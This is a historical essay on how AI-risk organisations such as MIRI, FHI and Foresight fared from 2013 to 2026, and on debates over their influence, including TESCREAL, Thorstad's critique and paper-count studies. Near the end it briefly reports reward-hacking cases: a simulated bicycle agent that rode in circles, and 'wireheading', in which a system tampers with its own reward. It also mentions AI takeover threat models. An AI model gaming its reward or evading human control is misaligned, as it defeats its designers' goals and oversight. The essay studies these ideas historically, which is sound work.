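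## What became of the positions, and how their influence is judged, 2013 to 2026

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, MIRI was still trying to solve the Friendly AI problem with mathematics. Ten years later its leaders no longer expected anyone to solve it in time and were asking governments to stop the AI laboratories. The other organisations of 2010 mostly kept their opinions, though some closed or were reorganised. MIRI had willingly sold the word "singularity" as part of its old name, the Singularity Institute. The word came back in 2025 and 2026, along with "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence", and was now used by chief executives, prize-winning scientists and the White House. Scholars disagree about how much of this the organisations deserve credit or blame for.

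### MIRI turns from research to a ban

Under its new name MIRI worked on puzzles about idealised reasoners, such as how a program could trust a successor at least as clever as itself. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most new results private, because publishing them might help someone build a dangerous AI. Its staff had given Karnofsky much the same reason in 2011 for having few results to show. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that its main new line of research had largely failed. In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post about "death with dignity". He dated it April Fools' Day, but he meant most of it, and he thought AI would probably wipe out humanity.

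In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should halt all large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In January 2024 MIRI put policy first among its priorities, public communication second and research third. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, then wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

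In 2000 Yudkowsky planned to resist regulation, go underground if necessary and keep Moore's law going. He and Soares now want a law against owning more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The policy combines Joy's call to give up a line of research with Hughes's proposal for international inspectors backed, as a last resort, by military force. Yudkowsky used to object to Joy's idea because someone would always break a ban, so it would stop only the careful people. He now answers that objection by proposing force against those who break it.

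That answer works only while inspectors can find the hardware. At present they would look for enormous data centres. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a system that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about ten in a decade, few enough to fit in a basement. A limit as low as eight chips therefore makes sense, but inspections would have to become more and more intrusive for as long as research on better methods continued.

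### A business, a closure and some survivors

Singularity University became a for-profit company at about the time it bought the Summit. Its main activity in 2010 was a graduate summer course, but it now mainly sells courses and events to executives. It had little part in the later argument about AI risk.

The Future of Humanity Institute had much more influence and a worse end. Oxford, whose name had given the institute respectability, closed it on 16 April 2024. By the institute's own account, the Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. By then one of its research groups had left to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

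Foresight added AI safety to its old interest in nanotechnology. It now gives grants for work on computer security, brain technology and ways to keep a world of many AI systems safe. The last area continues an idea of Foresight's former president, J. Storrs Hall, who expected many machines of similar ability to keep one another in check.

Hughes still ran IEET in July 2025, when Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025) interviewed him about whether the left could have its own futurism. He thought it could, as he had in 2007. Humanity+ has mattered less to the AI debate than some people who once sat on its board. One of them, Goertzel, founded SingularityNET, a network for trading AI services, in 2017, which kept the word "singularity" in use while most others avoided it.

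The AI researchers' association, AAAI, held a second presidential panel on the future of the field, which reported in March 2025. Of the 475 people who answered its survey, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The scepticism of 2009 had therefore survived in a narrower form, as doubt about scaling. The survey came before the striking gains of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what members think now.

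### The words come back

Sam Altman's June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" opens with the line "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Altman borrowed from each of the three schools that Yudkowsky distinguished in 2007. The event horizon comes from Vinge's school and the takeoff from Good's, but most of the essay follows Kurzweil's, as Altman describes a single smooth exponential that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. He also treated AI's help with AI research as an early, "larval" form of self-improvement.

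The strong versions of these ideas contradict one another, and Altman avoided this by taking the weak version of each. He wrote that we had passed the event horizon, but still forecast systems able to find new insights in 2026 and robots doing real-world tasks in 2027. In 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity. In the essay he treats the danger as a technical problem to solve on the way to making superintelligence cheap and widely available.

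*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) is a critical reading of earlier essays by Altman and Amodei. Altman had presented AGI as the next in a series of named ages of human history, leaving out contested technical choices and enormous investments. Amodei had written that AI would speed humanity towards a destination for which it was "already headed". The criticism of their rhetoric is fair, though such rhetoric isn't new. Smart compared acceleration to the growth of an embryo, and Ismail thought the technologies were coming whether people liked them or not. But a company's claim that something is inevitable can be both convenient and true, so the critique doesn't show how likely AGI is.

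In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, published a paper with others on an intelligence explosion. They used "intelligence explosion", Good's phrase from 1965, to mean something close to what he meant. Seventeen years earlier, the AAAI panel had reported "overall skepticism" about the idea.

The same month, "superintelligence" appeared in the title of a government document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump signed with the heads of leading technology companies. The Associated Press described the accord in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026). It is voluntary and deals with internal controls and outside auditors. Bostrom's book did more than anything else to make the word familiar. The accord, however, is between a government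 and companies racing to build such systems, which MIRI wants nobody to build.

#### How "AGI" travelled

"AGI" has the best-documented history of these terms. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a paper for Foresight's 1997 conference on nanotechnology. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, later suggested the term to Goertzel, who used it as the title of a 2007 book he edited with Cassio Pennachin. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) credits that book with coining it, and dates the term's arrival in the mainstream to 2018, when OpenAI announced that its mission was to make AGI benefit everyone.

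The different meanings of "singularity" are still easy to confuse. *Deep Hype* groups Kurzweil with Yudkowsky as more alarmed than Goertzel, though Kurzweil expected superhuman minds to be "transcendent servants". The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* (2026) defines the singularity as a threshold of self-improvement after which AI's growth sustains itself beyond human direction. It cites Vinge and Kurzweil, but its definition is closest to Good's. Almost twenty years earlier, Yudkowsky had complained about people mixing the meanings into a "Singularity paste".

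### How the field sustains itself

Two groups' use of the same word doesn't show that one learned it from the other, so several scholars have studied the people involved. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues treated AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

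They concluded that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. In their example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and takes a job building language models. In the evenings this person reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Once members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas keep reaching people outside the community.

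This matches what the Singularity Institute was already doing by 2011, when Less Wrong published its arguments and supplied its visiting fellows. Money later changed the scale of this work. Ahmed and colleagues point to 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund paid for many organisations and projects in the field. His cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt that year and the fund dissolved, but the community carried on, so it evidently didn't depend on one donor.

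Economists also recruit students, give prizes and read one another's papers, so the four activities don't by themselves make a field's conclusions suspect. It seems more unusual that so few outsiders checked the early work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers on existential risk left behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. Karnofsky had made a similar complaint in 2012.

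The community looks less uniform from inside. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more disagreement with it than expected. Some worried instead about inequality, the collapse of institutions, or people gradually losing power without any takeover. Asked about the community's mistakes, respondents mentioned insularity, too much reliance on theoretical arguments, and having encouraged the race to build AI. Seventeen volunteers can't represent a whole field, but their answers show that its members don't all agree with Yudkowsky.

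### Following an argument from book to book

In *Making AI Inevitable*, the Georgetown University political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini (2025) call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it likely. Fisher and Severini argue that the arguments of both kinds owe a great deal to singularitarians, even though the movement itself went out of fashion.

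For the strong kind, Fisher and Severini quote Altman's "Moore's Law for everything" and *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman distances himself from singularitarians, but he too extrapolates from the growth of computing hardware to technology in general and expects the result to be nearly uncontrollable. Fisher and Severini trace this pattern to Vinge and Kurzweil, and credit Vinge with adding competition, since he thought people would stop at nothing to be first. This belief matters for policy because it gives those who hold it a reason to join the race.

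Fisher and Severini make a more indirect case about Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* he set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini argue that singularitarian ideas had probably shaped the experts' answers, so the surveys hid the influence and made the forecast look scientific. They note that 31% of the people invited to the more recent survey replied, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the people who conducted it.

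These are serious faults in the survey, but inferring singularitarian influence from them is a guess. AI researchers might have reached the same dates by watching their own field, and the much larger 2023 poll gave a similar median, though most of its respondents had presumably never attended a Singularity Summit. Moore's law was also well known in Silicon Valley, so a businessman could extrapolate it without having read Kurzweil. The evidence of influence on Altman goes beyond resemblance, because his 2015 blog posts recommend Bostrom's book.

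### One ideology or several?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres make the strongest claim about influence. According to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the magazine. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here is a close relative of extropianism, and longtermism is the view that our effects on the distant future matter enormously. Torres (2023) reported in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile.

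Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the method: they read what leading figures in the pursuit of AGI had written, used journalists' reports on money and connections, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They argue that the seven ideologies share four things:

1. Common roots in twentieth-century eugenics, by way of transhumanism, and communities that overlap today.
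2. A belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, with AGI leading to one or the other.
3. Discriminatory attitudes, including a preoccupation with IQ.
4. Great influence, much of it through rich supporters such as Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Moskovitz.

They conclude that these ideologies drive the race to AGI, though they accept that many people working on it don't hold them.

The overlap is real. Bostrom, for example, helped to found two transhumanist organisations, wrote a central text of AI risk and became a leading longtermist. There is also uncomfortable evidence for the third point. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he had sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. The email is evidence about Bostrom and about what someone could post to that list, but not about why a company wants to build AGI.

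Globaia's guide to the paper lists three organisations of 2010, the Singularity Institute, Singularity University and the Singularity Summit, together under singularitarianism. They shared speakers and donors but disagreed about whether the singularity would go well by default, so the label isn't enough to predict what any of them would do next.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause and Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will decide much of it. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat the shared assumptions of a debate as a creed, because many effective altruists worry about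 AI without wanting to live for ever or settle the galaxy.

Brennan also thinks people disagree about priorities mostly because they disagree about facts. On this view, whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years, not on what they believe about people in the far future. This seems right when the risk is large, since extinction would kill people alive now. It is less convincing when the chance of extinction is, say, one in a million, because whether that risk should outrank malaria depends on whether you count trillions of future people.

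Hughes wrote another reply, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", with Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University. They think Gebru and Torres ignored the progressive wing of each philosophy and treated loosely connected people as a conspiracy. The second complaint is odd coming from Hughes, who in 2012 was writing about Thiel's money and a Singularitarian campaign to take over the transhumanist movement. He is more credible on the first, because he had spent twenty years in the progressive wing.

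*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method to the critics themselves, tracing their language about millenarianism to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. It may well be right, but it does not advance the argument, because both sides can have embarrassing intellectual origins.

#### Who needs an ideology?

Whether the ideologies "drive" the race depends on the date. In 2010 AGI was a poor business proposition. DeepMind's first large investor liked contrarian ideas, and another early investor later joined its board to talk about extinction. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with pledges from people worried about Google. These decisions are hard to explain without beliefs of the kind Gebru and Torres describe. By 2026 customers were paying tens of billions of dollars a year for AI, so even a company with no view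 about the singularity had a commercial reason to build more capable systems. The race would probably continue if the ideologies disappeared.

*Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* argues that "up wing" thought, which treats technology as a way to escape political disputes altogether, is now highly influential in large technology companies and the American government. The term fits Singularity University in 2010 quite well, but IEET held nearly the opposite view and wanted more politics.

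Gebru and Torres have another argument, which doesn't depend on where anyone's ideas came from. Engineers can test a system built for one purpose, such as reading X-rays, but they can't design adequate tests for a system that supposedly does everything, so Gebru and Torres want researchers to build well-defined tools. MIRI also thinks that nobody knows how to make a general superhuman system safe. Although the two camps dislike each other, they agree that companies shouldn't build AGI.

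They disagree over what to do about it. Torres criticised Yudkowsky for accepting military strikes on countries, even nuclear-armed ones, that break an AI treaty. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium, possibly a permanent one, and asks how anybody would enforce it without threatening force.

### Thorstad's case against the hypothesis

In "Against the singularity hypothesis", published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that it is implausible that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He thinks this would require faster and longer-lasting growth than the record supports. If he is right, historians have to look harder at friendships and money to explain why the hypothesis became popular. If the hypothesis is true and the evidence for it is good, its popularity needs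 little explanation beyond people noticing the evidence.

He gives several reasons. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One slow step, such as running experiments, can hold up everything else. Physical limits and costs slow progress. Exponential growth in computing power has also tended to produce much slower growth in what computers can do. He argues that expecting all these obstacles to be overcome at once requires unusually strong evidence, which he doesn't find in Chalmers's proportionality thesis or Bostrom's equation.

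On the first reason, Fisher and Severini cite economists' measurements suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years across a wide range of fields. At that rate, keeping progress steady for 50 years would require about fourteen times as much research effort at the end as at the start. So far the world has supplied the extra effort by training more researchers.

AI might supply research effort far more quickly. If the amount of AI research labour doubled every year, it would outpace a fall in productivity of about 5% a year. But productivity falls because people have already made the easy discoveries, so faster research would also make it fall faster. The outcome then depends on whether an AI twice as good at research can do more than the extra work needed for the next doubling. Yudkowsky called this quantity *k*, and nobody had measured it.

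So Thorstad gives a strong reason to doubt anyone who is confident of an intelligence explosion, but he can't rule one out. His argument is weaker against the fear of AI than it would have been in 2008. Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers might be enough for disaster, and a machine doesn't need to be a thousand times cleverer than people to be hard to switch off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper about what might follow AGI, cites both Thorstad's article and Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

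### Counting papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) estimated the field's growth by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from roughly 35 a year to about 1,300.

Harms that affect society directly were mentioned in 11% of the safety papers, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva and Oduro attribute this partly to the intellectual roots that Gebru and Torres describe, but their count can't test that explanation because they assume it from the start. They also define safety to include interpreting models and preventing misuse, so a paper on how to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions counts as safety even if its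 author rejects the idea of superintelligence.

Their more telling observation is that most of the safety frameworks AI companies publish concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control, and have no threshold for discrimination. Of these three risks, the Singularity Institute specialised only in loss of control. Joy and the Lifeboat Foundation had warned about engineered diseases, and the AAAI panel about malware that learns. Governments had also worried about weapons and hacking for decades, independently of them.

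In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences. They calculated that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that about 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. This fits the picture of the safety community as insular, though it applies to ethics researchers as well. The separation may be less sharp than the 83.1% figure suggests, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

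Roytburg and Miller also trace AI safety to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned the worries into research questions about machine learning. A map of co-authors can't confirm that history, but the 2016 paper is more useful evidence. Its six authors included Amodei, who had joined Karnofsky's call with Tallinn in 2011, and Christiano, who had spent a week on one of the institute's problems in 2012. The paper credits MIRI with studying some of the same problems more philosophically, including "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own reward, as Omohundro's chess robot tampers with its counter. It also argues that researchers can study accidents without bringing up extreme scenarios, which is probably why so many were willing to.

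### Would the alarm have come anyway?

The rival explanation is that progress in machine learning would have raised the same concerns without any of these organisations. The worry is certainly older than they are, and people seem to reinvent these ideas whenever technology moves fast enough. Turing expressed the worry in 1951, and Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they became more capable. Fisher and Severini found an even earlier forerunner of the accelerating curve in the work of the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from coal production to propose a law of acceleration in 1904 and expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

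Machine learning researchers also kept running into small examples of the problem. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. The following year Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best behaviour. Russell was therefore thinking about badly specified rewards before the Singularity Institute existed, and is unlikely to have needed Omohundro's explanation of them in 2014.

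But Ng proved the same theorem and drew a different lesson. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Working closely on the technology clearly isn't enough to settle the matter. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for the same breakthroughs, but Hinton and Bengio became alarmed while LeCun has remained unconvinced.

Hinton's account gives some support to both explanations. When he left Google in May 2023, he said that a few people had believed machines could become smarter than humans, but that he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more. He already knew the idea, and progress changed his estimate of when it would happen. He didn't say who the few people were.

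Even without these organisations, some fear of powerful AI would surely have appeared by 2023, when millions of people were talking to chatbots. It is much less obvious that a safety conference would have taken place in 2015, that DeepMind would have started with a founder who called AI his number one risk, or that a trained group of researchers would have been ready when politicians began asking questions. Less than two weeks after the extinction statement of May 2023, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited such warnings while proposing new measures to govern AI, so it mattered that somebody had written the statement.

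Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations, and they aren't equally available.

| Evidence | If the organisations mattered | If progress alone was enough | What there is so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Concern grows before impressive results | Concern follows each breakthrough | Institutes and donors came before 2012, but most money and papers came after |
| Distinctive ideas | Later writers share odd examples and terms | Later writers share only the general worry | "AGI" and *Concrete Problems* can be traced, while many warnings are general |
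| People who never met the argument | They worry less than similar colleagues | They worry about as much | No clean comparison |
| Letters and drafts | Plans change after contact with the argument | Plans change after seeing new systems | Altman's and Tallinn's early records point to contact, Hinton's account mostly to new systems |

The second row is probably the most promising. Scholars of medieval manuscripts work out which scribe copied which text by looking for shared mistakes, because two people rarely make the same odd error independently. The AI debate has similarly distinctive examples, such as the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI made famous by Bostrom that turns the world into paperclips. A researcher who independently worries about losing control of machines has no reason to mention paperclips. Someone could search early papers, lecture notes and company emails for such examples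 and see whether the writers used them before or after they began to take the danger seriously.

The third row is harder, because by 2023 almost every AI researcher had heard the argument, so any comparison group must come from records made before then. The 25 members of AAAI's 2009 panel would be a good starting point. Historians know what the panel reported and when, most members saw the same later breakthroughs, and some publicly changed their minds while others did not.
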